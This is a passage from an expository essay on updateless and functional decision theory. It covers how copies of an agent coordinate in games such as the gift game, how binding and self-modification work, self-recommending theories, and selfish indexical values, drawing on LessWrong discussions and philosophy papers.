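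*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one attempt to make UDT precise, an algorithm that searches in a fixed order. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries every policy in turn and looks for a mathematical proof that adopting the policy would bring that outcome about. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. Copies that run this search in the same order will stop at the same policy.

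### Whether the correction was needed

One defender replied on LessWrong that UDT1 had not failed, because the mathematical intuition could supply the missing coordination. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will answer B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is just as certain that copy 1 will answer A whatever copy 2 does, then copy 1 prefers A, copy 2 prefers B, and they collect $10 each.

Vladimir Nesov objected that this explained nothing, because the defender had chosen the winning answers first and then written beliefs to fit. The same method could make UDT1 give the worst possible answer to any problem. The defender then proposed conditions that don't mention which answers win. Each copy should be certain what would follow from each output, its expectations should come true, and they should still come true if someone intervened to change its output. In the numbered-copies problem, only beliefs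 that lead to $10 meet all these conditions.

Nesov still asked why a copy should be certain of anything when nothing in the problem settles what the other will do. The defender did not expect the conditions to work in general. Two sets of beliefs also pass the test, one for each winning arrangement, so whoever builds the copies must still give both the same set. Choosing that set looks a lot like applying UDT1.1's tie-breaking rule to beliefs. UDT1 can succeed if its beliefs already coordinate the copies, but nobody has shown how it would arrive at those beliefs by itself.

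In a later exchange on LessWrong about what UDT1.1 adds, one participant argued that it lets agents reach equilibria that UDT1 cannot reach, rather than helping them choose the best of several. The participant gave two games to show the difference.

In the first game, two players sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. Both win $100 if both press button 1, both win $200 if both press button 2, and they win nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria, but the players have the same input, so UDT1 only has to compare "we both press 1" with "we both press 2", and it chooses the second and gets the $200.

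In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing otherwise. Obeying is the only equilibrium. But if UDT1 has to prove what follows from each output, a player told to press button 1 cannot prove that it will win $500 if everyone with that instruction complies, because the other player may have a different instruction. UDT1.1 can prove that the policy "do as you are told" wins $500.

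The other participant answered that choosing the best policy is still a way of choosing an equilibrium, and that UDT1 with sensible beliefs would obey in the second game anyway. The second point seems right, because obeying gives a better result whatever the other player does. Even an ordinary causal reasoner would obey, and UDT1 fails only because of the proof requirement. The numbered copies are a better test, because neither letter is the better choice until the copies have a rule for using their numbers.

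This bears on functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) notes that the theory's published form selects an action for the current observation rather than a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to select whole policies, but they set the difference aside on the grounds that it matters only when several agents interact. Copies with different experiences are such a case, so the difference matters for them.

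### Value by the prior

The most direct argument for following the policy is that no other way of choosing has a higher expected value by the prior. "Do whatever looks best after updating" is itself a policy, so an agent that chooses among policies can always pick that one, while an agent that always updates can't pick any other. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent that selects policies does better whenever the two methods disagree. They trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing by whole policies.

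In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, an agent faces two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Otherwise it is empty. Agents that update take both boxes, because they can see the money and nothing they do will change it. The predictor usually foresees this, so they average $11,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million averages $990,010.

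Such an agent has to compare whole policies without conditioning on what it has seen. If it looks at the full box, treats the million as certain, and then chooses a policy for every situation, it will choose one that takes both boxes. This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

The argument's weak point is that it measures success by a prior the agent no longer believes. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a LessWrong essay, accepts that the updateless act is, roughly speaking, bad given what the agent now believes. It considers four motivations that could persuade someone who was not updateless to begin with. They might commit in advance to doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to. They might care about what happens in branches they are not in. They might suspect that they are a simulation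 Omega is running to predict the real agent's choice, in which case paying earns the real agent $10,000. Or they might turn to UDT because of the failures of the alternatives.

Some of these reasons apply to copies better than others. A copy in the red room has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation, and it may never have had a chance to commit. Caring about what happens elsewhere is much easier to defend for copies, because the green room is real and someone is in it. But a copy that cares enough about its twin would pull the lever even after updating, so this reason does not yet favour updatelessness.

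The essay treats the last reason as the strongest. Updateful theories require an agent to assign probabilities to which observer it is, and the essay considers such reasoning dubious and open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. The green and red rooms case lends this some support, since the copies' reasoning there leads them to accept a deal worth −$20. But causal copies that divide responsibility among themselves can avoid that loss while still updating, so the case is better evidence that updating is risky than that agents should give it up.

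### No wish to be bound

An updateless agent also has no use for contracts or other ways of binding itself, because it already does whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. An agent that follows CDT can benefit from them, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an example involving copies. The copies will play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

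The agent can rewrite its own decision procedure before the copying, and each copy can do so afterwards. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes both copies cooperate, because that one change will determine what both of them do. If the agent misses that chance, CDT doesn't recommend the rewrite to either copy later, because each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own and expects cooperating to lower its own payoff by 1. The agent's goals and the payoffs are the same at both times.

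An updateless agent that treats the copies' choices as linked cooperates whether or not it had a chance to commit before the copies diverged. This matters for copies that separated before any of them had considered the problem. An agent that relies on binding itself does well only in situations that begin after it has bound itself.

### Why information does no harm

Good's theorem about free evidence fails for updateful agents in counterfactual mugging, but its conclusion holds for an updateless agent as long as nobody penalises the agent merely for observing. An extra observation gives the agent more policies to choose from, and it can still follow any of the old ones by ignoring the observation. The expected value of its best policy under the prior therefore cannot fall.

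*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob gets the highest payoff by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so an updateful Alice shows it. But Bob knows this, so when she hides a card he concludes that it is high and says 1, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. The Alice with the low card gives up 25 cents so that the Alice with the high card can save 75.

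An updateful Alice does worse if she looks at her card than if she plays without seeing it. An updateless Alice can look, know which card she holds, and still lose only 25 cents on average.

In 2024 Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to a LessWrong post that portrayed updateless agents as afraid of information. He wrote that updateless agents do learn, and that learning for them means reacting to new information as their past selves would want them to in that branch. He argued that an agent that does this stays coordinated with the selves who saw something else, so it has no need to stay ignorant of anything unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing.

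The post's author agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said that the fearful picture was partly for illustration. The remaining worry was which information an agent should let its actions depend on. The agent has to use its prior to decide this, and agents with different priors may decide in ways that conflict. Yudkowsky's account answers the charge of wilful ignorance well, but it makes the agent's choice depend on what its past self would have wanted, and so on how good that self's prior was.

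### The hard case of the gift game

The gift game is hardest when the copies' costs are 1 and 3. UDT1.1 handles that case by working out, before looking at the actual costs, what each entry in the policy adds to a copy's average payoff:

| Own cost, other's cost | What giving adds to each copy's average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | ¼ × (2 − 1) = +0.25 |
| 1, 3 | ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 2 = +0.25 |
| 3, 1 | ¼ × (−3) + ¼ × 2 = −0.25 |
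| 3, 3 | ¼ × (2 − 3) = −0.25 |

The best policy is to give in the first two cases and refuse in the other two, for an average of +0.5. A copy that sees that its own cost is 1 and its twin's is 3 follows the second row and gives, losing 1. On the updateless view, the gift is justified because if the costs had been reversed, the twin would have followed the same row and given the copy 2.

That compensation lies in a branch that did not happen, so the low-cost copy's own reward is just as hypothetical as Omega's $10,000 in counterfactual mugging. The gift game looks less demanding because both copies exist, but only the low-cost copy's twin actually gains.

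Choosing by the prior is not enough to produce this result. The copy must also treat its choice of policy as a choice for both copies. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two ingredients by comparing theories on the transparent boxes and on a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. The gift game, in the last column, needs both:

| Theory | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Gift game, average per copy |
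|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful causal | Takes both | Defects | 0 |
| Updateful evidential | Takes both | Cooperates | +0.25 |
| Updateless causal | Takes one | Defects | 0 |
| Updateless evidential | Takes one | Cooperates | +0.5 |

An updateless causal copy chooses its own policy while holding its twin's fixed, so giving looks like a pure loss. An updateful evidential copy sees that its choice is linked to its twin's, but relies on that link only when both would lose the same amount by giving. Updateless decision theory (UDT) links their choices by treating both copies as running one algorithm, which must give the same output for the same input.

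### Same code, same prior, shared values

Dai described UDT1.1 as a straightforward fix only where all agents have the same source code and preferences. If their code differs, a copy that chooses *f*\* cannot be sure that the others are following it too. The numbered copies also need the same tie-breaking rule, even if they match in every other way.

The copies also need the same prior. Suppose that after they separate, copy 1 comes to think there might be a small bonus for the arrangement "B on 1, A on 2", and lets this change the prior it uses to rank policies. Copy 1 now ranks that policy first, so it answers B. Copy 2 still follows "A on 1, B on 2" and also answers B. They get nothing, although each followed the best policy by its own prior. The shared prior must also cover every situation the copies later encounter. *Embedded Agency* warns that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self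 can foresee every possible situation, which real agents cannot do.

The last requirement is that the weight a copy gives to each copy's interests stays the same whatever it sees. A utility function over execution histories describes the world from outside, so it can refer to the copy in the red room or the copy in the green room, but not to "me". It can still value the copies unequally. For example, both copies in the gift game could care only about the one in the red room. The other copy would then give no matter how much it lost by doing so, and the red-room copy would never give anything.

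Indexical values, such as caring about "what I get", break this condition as soon as the copies separate. The table that yields +0.5 avoids this problem by averaging over both positions, as the agent would have done the evening before. A selfish copy that follows the result therefore lets its earlier self decide both how likely each branch was and whose payoff counts. Dai thinks humans seem to have indexical values, and considers what to do about them a large open problem in decision theory.

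## The case for updating, and for binding copies in advance

Suppose that in the gift game one copy would lose 1 unit by giving and its twin would lose 3. If the first copy keeps to the shared policy, it loses 1 unit and knows that it will get nothing back. Defenders of updating think this knowledge settles what the copy should do. In their view, an agent acts to get what it wants in its actual situation, so its acts should be judged by its present beliefs and aims. Nothing the copy can do now will produce the gain that justified the policy.

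### What a copy can still affect

Wolfgang Schwarz argues along these lines in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique that began as a referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose someone has a secret that would ruin them, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face anything similar again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because this victim has already been threatened and must choose between losing $1 and being ruined.

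Schwarz admits this isn't much of an objection. Each side finds the other's answer irrational, and neither can prove its case from premises both accept.

A separate argument, about control, is a stronger challenge to the other side. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A very reliable predictor has put $100 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box. A second box is empty. The agent takes one box or both, and then, before opening anything, bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

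| Choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor bets "right" when the time comes. So a follower of CDT, who foresees this, ends up with one of the two "right" rows. Yet whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right".

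Ahmed counts this against CDT, arguing that if it is irrational to choose an act that one knows to be worse than an alternative, it should be just as irrational to choose a sequence of acts that one knows to be worse than another. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only the choice in front of it, and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. Two strangers who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but that doesn't show that either chose badly.

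Copies really are separate agents, so the argument applies to them without any analogy. Updateless theorists can answer that copies' choices are linked, which is a strong answer for identical copies in identical situations. It is much weaker in the red room, because the copy in the green room has no lever, and in the gift game with unequal costs.

### Whose average counts

Updateless theorists point to their agents' better results. Schwarz responds that this depends on what one measures. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. The updateless agent does better only if we also count the threats it never receives. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count them. But the engineer would also have to consider who else is around, because someone might punish agents for using functional decision theory.

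A follower of functional decision theory considers what would follow if the theory itself recommended something different, as well as what would follow if their own dispositions were different. Schwarz imagines a person who knows that having a child would make them miserable, but who would rather exist in misery than not exist. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist, so it recommends that they have one. A follower of causal decision theory in the same position stays childless and has a much better life.

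Two participants in a LessWrong exchange about counterfactual mugging debated a similar point. One called the argument from averages circular, because it counts the $10,000 from a branch the agent knows to be unreal in order to show that such branches should count. The other replied that people study decision theory to guide later choices, and they do so when the coin could still land either way. The first participant, who favoured paying for other reasons, agreed that this supports committing in advance. It still doesn't explain why someone who had no chance to commit should pay.

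Schwarz's own remedy is to change what agents care about rather than their decision theory. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, twins get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who cares as much about the other's prison time as her own never does worse by staying silent. If the other stays silent, her silence makes their combined sentence two years instead of ten, and if the other confesses, it is ten years whatever she does.

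For copies this is a practical suggestion, since caring about one's twin also removes the conflict in the gift game. Even an agent that cares only about itself could have reason to give its copies that concern before they separate, which would bind them through their values.

### Binding before the copies separate

An updateful agent that foresees the gift game can bind itself more directly, by rewriting itself the evening before to follow the best shared policy. Even a follower of CDT has reason to do this, because a single rewrite at that point determines what both copies do. The low-cost copy later gives because its program leaves it no alternative. The copies' behaviour alone would not distinguish them from updateless ones.

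Few decision theorists object to committing in advance. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to taking only the closed box before the prediction should do so.

In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne based a general defence of standard decision theory on this. Their main example is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, first a half, then a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units.

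No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so Eve gains by accepting each one, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all, gains 1 unit from the apple, loses 10 and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take the first hundred pieces, refuse the rest and keep nearly all the benefit. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, not from her decision theory.

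Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the idea behind this defence the *Binding Principle*. Under this principle, a theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents that cannot bind themselves.

The principle would excuse many losses, including one in another of Arntzenius's cases. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 after hearing "win", and losing $1 to losing $2 after hearing "lose". She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 overall. A follower of CDT ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

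If the follower of EDT could bind herself before the first announcement, she would back the Yankees too. By the Binding Principle, her losses are then no objection to EDT.

### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Being able to bind itself gives an agent more options, which changes the decision problem it faces. Meacham argues that we can't excuse a theory's bad recommendations when binding is impossible by pointing to its good recommendations when binding is possible.

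Defenders of CDT have argued similarly about a case called Death in Damascus. A man must spend the next day in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has already arranged to wait in the city where he expects to find him. Whichever city the man settles on, CDT then favours the other. The problem goes away if he can choose by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict. But as Meacham points out, the coin raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%, so he is no longer in the same predicament. Omniscience would also help him, and nobody thinks that excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

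Meacham does accept a nearby principle, that a bad result is no mark against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. It doesn't rescue CDT or EDT, because other theories can avoid these results. Meacham constructs one called *committal decision theory*. It ranks strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, by

value of strategy = Σ (initial probability of outcome, given strategy) × (initial utility of outcome).

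The agent then does what the best strategy assigns to the problem it faces. It acts as it would have bound itself to act, without needing willpower, foresight or any actual commitment. This idea is very close to Dai's. Meacham's draft is from May 2009, three months before Dai published the first updateless algorithm.

Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current beliefs. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by those beliefs, the objection assumes the standard theory, and if it means following committal decision theory, the agent already complies. The objection therefore doesn't refute committal theory on neutral grounds, but the reply gives a defender of updating no reason to give up updating. Meacham thinks we have to choose between the theories by what they recommend in particular cases, and concedes that some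 of committal theory's recommendations are awkward. For example, under committal theory a drinker should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, even if she expects to get drunk.

Copies also raise the question of whether the formula should use the original agent's aims or the copy's. Meacham offers a variant that uses the agent's current utilities instead of its initial ones. If the copy in the red room now wants money for the person in the red room, whoever that might have been, then under the variant it should leave the lever alone, because pulling never benefits that person. Under the first formula it should pull, because the original agent hoped for a gain without favoring any copy.

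### What binding cannot reach

Suppose an agent gets its first chance to bind itself at ten o'clock, and the possible commitment is to pay Omega $100 on heads. Whether it takes the chance depends on what has already happened:

| Situation at ten o'clock | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Omega has not yet tossed the coin or predicted the agent's choice | Binds itself to pay | Binds itself to pay |
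| The coin has landed unseen, and Omega has yet to make its prediction | Binds itself to pay | Binds itself to pay |
| Omega has made its prediction, but the agent has not seen the coin | Does not bind | Binds itself to pay |
| The agent knows that the coin landed heads | Does not bind | Does not bind |

An agent can still have reason to bind itself after the coin toss if it hasn't seen the result, because the coin may have landed tails and binding can influence what Omega predicts. Once Omega has made its prediction, a follower of CDT sees only the risk of losing $100, so it doesn't bind itself. A follower of EDT still does, because binding is evidence that Omega predicted payment. Neither binds itself after learning the result.

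Meacham describes an extreme version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. Binding can't help a follower of CDT in this case, because the agent never has a chance to influence the prediction.

A follower of CDT would build, or turn itself into, an agent called "Son of CDT". According to *Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles about AI and mathematics, this agent takes one box if Omega bases its prediction on examining the agent itself. But if Omega examined the parent and worked out what it would build, Son of CDT takes both. It acts as if it controls things correlated with its choice only if its creation also caused them. Any agents it builds inherit the same cut-off. So the commitment doesn't cover a prediction based on a scan of the parent at 9.59, even if Omega makes the prediction at noon.

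CDT gives its follower a reason to write such an exception into its successor, though a commenter on LessWrong saw none. If the prediction doesn't depend on the rewrite, a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more, whatever the closed box contains.

For copies, the copying is a similar cut-off. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying but not after it, as in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma. Arbital describes the moment of creation as having "magical significance" for Son of CDT. A defender of updating can reply that the moment matters for an ordinary reason, which is that the agent can influence its twin before then but not afterwards.

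### Whether a theory that would replace itself is refuted

By CDT's own standard, then, some agents who follow it should stop following it. Brian Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982 by treating the choice of a decision theory as itself a decision problem. A theory is *self-recommending* if, by its own standard, it is among the best theories to use.

A theory can fail this test without being at fault, because people who expect to forget things, acquire new values or lapse from a rule may want a different rule for their future selves. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to update properly, keep their values and follow the theory. CDT still fails in Satan's Apple, where an agent who follows it would prefer to use a rule that stops at a hundred pieces. EDT fails when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, since an agent who follows it takes both boxes but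 would prefer to follow a theory that recommends taking one. Both theories would pass if we considered only agents that can bind themselves, which is one reason the Binding Principle is attractive.

The test applies less clearly to selfish copies. If "me" in "money for me" refers to a different person after the copying, the original agent should expect its successors to have different values. Its wish to bind them is then like a philanthropist's wish to bind a future self who he expects will be greedy, and Meacham's restrictions exclude such cases.

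Pettigrew argues in *On choosing how to choose* (2023) that no theory that fails the test can be correct. A correct theory identifies exactly which options are rationally permissible. If it classifies its own use as impermissible, then using a theory that gives only correct verdicts must be impermissible. Pettigrew finds that absurd for an ideal agent that can apply the theory without difficulty.

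The test concerns a single choice of theory at a single time, so philosophers can't dismiss it by saying that each choice belongs to a different self, as some do with arguments about losing sequences of choices. But passing it proves little, because a theory that permits everything also passes.

Pettigrew shows that Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory recommends itself, while Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to risk, does not. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) confirm that theories accommodating risk can undermine themselves. Pettigrew had mostly found rules for agents with imprecise probabilities self-undermining, but the three conclude that these rules never straightforwardly undermine themselves, though they often require the agent to coordinate its choices as an expected utility maximiser would.

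Savage's version assumes that the agent's options are independent of the state of the world, so its success is not evidence about Newcomb's problem. For that problem, defenders of CDT rely on a distinction between a theory worth adopting and one that is rational to follow. If a billionaire paid people to believe that 91 is prime, acquiring the belief might be rational, but the belief would still be false, because 91 is 7 × 13. Allan Gibbard and William Harper said much the same about Newcomb's problem, where a predictor who richly rewards irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction when they say that an act is right if it maximises happiness, yet advise people not to decide by calculating happiness.

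This reply also weakens Pettigrew's argument where predictors are involved. Pettigrew scores a theory by the results of the acts it recommends, but a predictor responds to the theory an agent holds and so changes the options the agent will get. A theory could recommend the best act in every situation and still leave the agent worse off for holding it. Satan's Apple is a bigger problem for CDT, because nobody there rewards or punishes Eve for her theory, and she loses 9 units through her own choices.

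### Resolute choice and loyalty to a past self

A resolute agent does not need the contract or the rewrite. McClennen and Gauthier both defended resoluteness as part of rationality, and their view is attractive partly because it ties rationality more closely to success.

McClennen and Gauthier seem to differ on whether a resolute agent acts against its preferences. Sylvester Kollin, commenting on the Alignment Forum, recalls that McClennen never describes resolute choice this way, and attributes the idea to Gauthier's 1997 work. Steele and Stefánsson's doubt about what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences therefore applies to Gauthier's version rather than McClennen's. Meacham notes that both philosophers, unlike committal decision theory, require the agent to have actually committed itself earlier, which copies often won't have done.

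A recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum tries to fill that gap by proposing a single general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Keeping this commitment means cooperating with one's past self. The essay calls the study of this commitment "commitment theory". It does not call the resulting acts rational, and it leaves the question of which acts are rational to ordinary decision theory.

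Its test case is a variant of William MacAskill's Bomb. An agent must choose between two boxes. The left-hand box contains a visible bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right-hand box will cover the room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right-hand box. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left-hand box, since an agent with that policy would almost certainly have found it empty and avoided the cleaning. The essay agrees that the commitment requires this, but describes the agent as loyal and extremely unlucky, and calls it an empirical question whether a human could go through with it.

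This explains how the two camps could agree about what to commit to and still disagree about what is rational. It also suits copies well, because both copies in the gift game have the same past self. If each is loyal to that past self, they follow the same policy without negotiating.

However, the commitment has a starting date, so it has the same limit as any other binding. The essay's author thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody had modelled them precisely enough before they committed. It matters more for copies, because a twin that separated before the commitment is a very precise model of the agent as it was then.

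### Two updateless players and one causal player

So far, binding has meant becoming more like an updateless agent. Wei Dai devised a puzzle in which a CDT agent has good reason to avoid that. There are three players. Two are updateless and run the same program, and the third follows CDT. Omega picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. All three know the setup, but nobody knows who their opponent is. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

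An updateless player in the game has an even chance of facing the other updateless player, whose choice will match its own. Cooperating is therefore worth

½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5,

and defecting is worth 1, because everyone would then defect. So the updateless players cooperate. The causal player defects and gets 5 whenever Omega picks it. If it converted, all three would cooperate and it would get 3.

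The advantage grows in a larger group. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a tournament with one causal player and 99 followers of logical decision theory, the family that includes updateless and functional decision theory. If everyone plays everyone else once with the same payoffs, each logical player gets 98 × 3 = 294, compared with 99 if all of them defected. The causal player gets 99 × 5 = 495, but would get only 297 if it switched to logical decision theory.

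Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to credit CDT with this success. A logical player with a slightly different program, whose choices no longer matched the others', could also defect and do just as well. The contest is also arguably unfair, because the logical player faces 98 opponents who will copy its choice and the causal player faces none. Yudkowsky still concedes that such cases technically refute the claim that logical decision theory does well on every fair problem where CDT does, and that the tournament seems reasonably natural.

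Another reply is that the puzzle shows only the value of being wrongly taken for a copy. The payoffs support this. If the players could recognise one another, the updateless ones would defect against the causal player, which would then get 1 and could gain 2 by becoming updateless. Dai objects that nobody is deceived, because every player knows that one of them follows CDT and assigns the right probability to facing it. "Wrongly taken" is therefore too strong, since the causal player benefits because the others cannot tell it from a copy and cooperate despite knowing the risk.

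This shows that converting doesn't always benefit the agent, which weakens the argument that every agent would choose to become updateless if it could. It gives weaker support to a copy that is tempted to drop a shared policy. In the gift game, a copy that alone stopped giving would average +1, since its twin would still give half the time, and the twin would average −0.5. But if the reasoning that persuades one copy to stop also persuades the other, both get 0.

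## The case for letting diverged copies bargain as separate parties

Updateless theorists and defenders of advance binding both get copies to cooperate by having them run the same procedure. Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, came to think this was the wrong way to coordinate an agent's copies, later selves and versions in branches that did not happen. Nesov compares it to getting cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by making the two players identical.

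### Shared values, separate procedures

Copies rarely stay identical for long. One may have an hour to think and another only a second, so their searches may settle on different policies. A designer can tell every copy to stop searching after the same number of steps, but Nesov regards this as a workaround. The copies may also be working on different problems, and then they have no reason to use the same amount of computing power.

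Nesov proposes that copies share a fixed definition of values and let everything else differ. They would then coordinate as unrelated agents do, much as two firms can keep a contract without thinking alike. The shared values would have to make sense in any situation a copy might land in, even one whose physical laws the copy does not know. They would also have to keep giving weight to what happens in all the other situations. Nesov thinks each requirement is fairly easy to meet alone, but does not know how to meet both together.

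In the gift game, valuing both copies' payoffs equally would be enough. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would have to keep valuing the $10,000 on tails after it has seen heads. Nesov's proposal therefore keeps much of what is controversial about updatelessness, but moves it from the decision procedure into the agent's values.

Wei Dai agreed that unrelated agents might be able to cooperate so generally, but did not see how anyone knew that they could. The known results give this doubt some support. According to *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay that develops an idea of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, the strongest results concern agents crafted for specific games. Nobody has shown that general reasoners would cooperate in the same way.

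### Coalitions that a copy can leave

Nesov later described how such cooperation might work. Agents would negotiate many smaller contracts, each applying only to those that sign it, instead of following one policy that covers everything.

A contract could include parties that do not exist. An agent that has calculated that the hundredth digit of pi is odd seems to have no reason to deal with a hypothetical agent that found it to be even. But it may have reason to deal with a third agent that has not done the calculation and takes both of the others equally seriously. The "even" agent therefore has some influence in a three-way negotiation. For copies, the third agent can be the agent that existed the evening before. The low-cost copy in the gift game can deal, through that earlier agent, with the copy it would have faced had the costs been reversed.

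Nesov suggests that each party could carry out a contract by building the same small sub-agent into itself and giving that sub-agent some influence over what the party does. UDT is then the special case in which the sub-agent is an idealised earlier self that controls all of the party's behaviour.

Nesov has also considered an agent that learns its goals from its surroundings, so that its versions in different surroundings come to want different things. A less informed version that they all share works out a bargain for those that still listen to it. A version that stops listening leaves the coalition, and Nesov suggests that this could set a natural limit on how updateless an agent is.

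Letting copies leave the coalition can lower their average payoff. In the gift game, a selfish copy with a cost of 1 would leave on learning that its twin's cost is 3. If the coalition can promise gifts only when both costs are 1, each copy's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The coalition can keep the low-cost copy only if its members care about each other or there is some way to bind them.

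DiGiovanni also treats an agent's selves as separate parties, but reaches a conclusion closer to ordinary updating. The argument follows the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*, in which an earlier self matters to a later one only as another agent it might need to coordinate with. On this view, forming an intention does not oblige a later self to act on it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

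DiGiovanni illustrates this with a driver who rescues someone from the desert because he predicts that the passenger will pay him in the city. There, the driver meets the passenger's mother, who values the passenger's life as much as the passenger does. He is too frail to hurt anyone, and he demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it because her child is already safe. On DiGiovanni's view, the passenger's later self is in the same position as the mother, and sharing the earlier self's values does not commit it to the earlier self's plan.

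### Whether the copies still want the same thing

Nesov's proposal needs a definition of values that stays the same across copies. Selfish copies may lack one, because their values are indexical.

Dai gives an example in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai's LessWrong post about how selfish agents could work. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but if the copy is still the same kind of egoist, it will take the 1 unit. The original therefore has reason to become a different kind of agent before it is copied. Dai calls values like these *reflectively inconsistent*, meaning that an agent with them would change them if it could.

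The post describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent could care only about what it perceives. It could have fixed preferences about the whole world that include a detailed description of one individual to favour. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. A copy of this third kind stops caring about copies in the green room as soon as it sees red walls. Only the second design is stable, but humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

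One commenter replied that an agent needs only a pointer to itself. Such a pointer works like a stored position in a computer file, which refers to the same data while it stays on the same computer but to something else on a computer with different files. This explains how ordinary people can be selfish without a description of themselves. It also shows what goes wrong in copying, because both copies inherit the same pointer but it refers to a different person in each.

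UDT rules out indexical values because its utility function cannot refer to "me". Some forum writers conclude that causal and updateless theorists only disagree about what agents care about, and that arguing over which side is rational is a dispute about words. Dai agrees that indexical values explain much of why people find UDT counterintuitive. But Dai argues that it is unsatisfactory to recommend that an agent simply act on its indexical values if it would discard them as soon as it could rewrite itself.

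It is less clear what the agent should replace them with. It could *freeze* its values by writing its present preferences into a fixed utility function. Or it could decide that letting observations change its values was a mistake and *rewind* them. Dai notes that if it rewinds to before its first observation, it is no longer selfish. Dai does not choose between these options, and adds that people might reasonably keep a decision theory that fails by its own standards.

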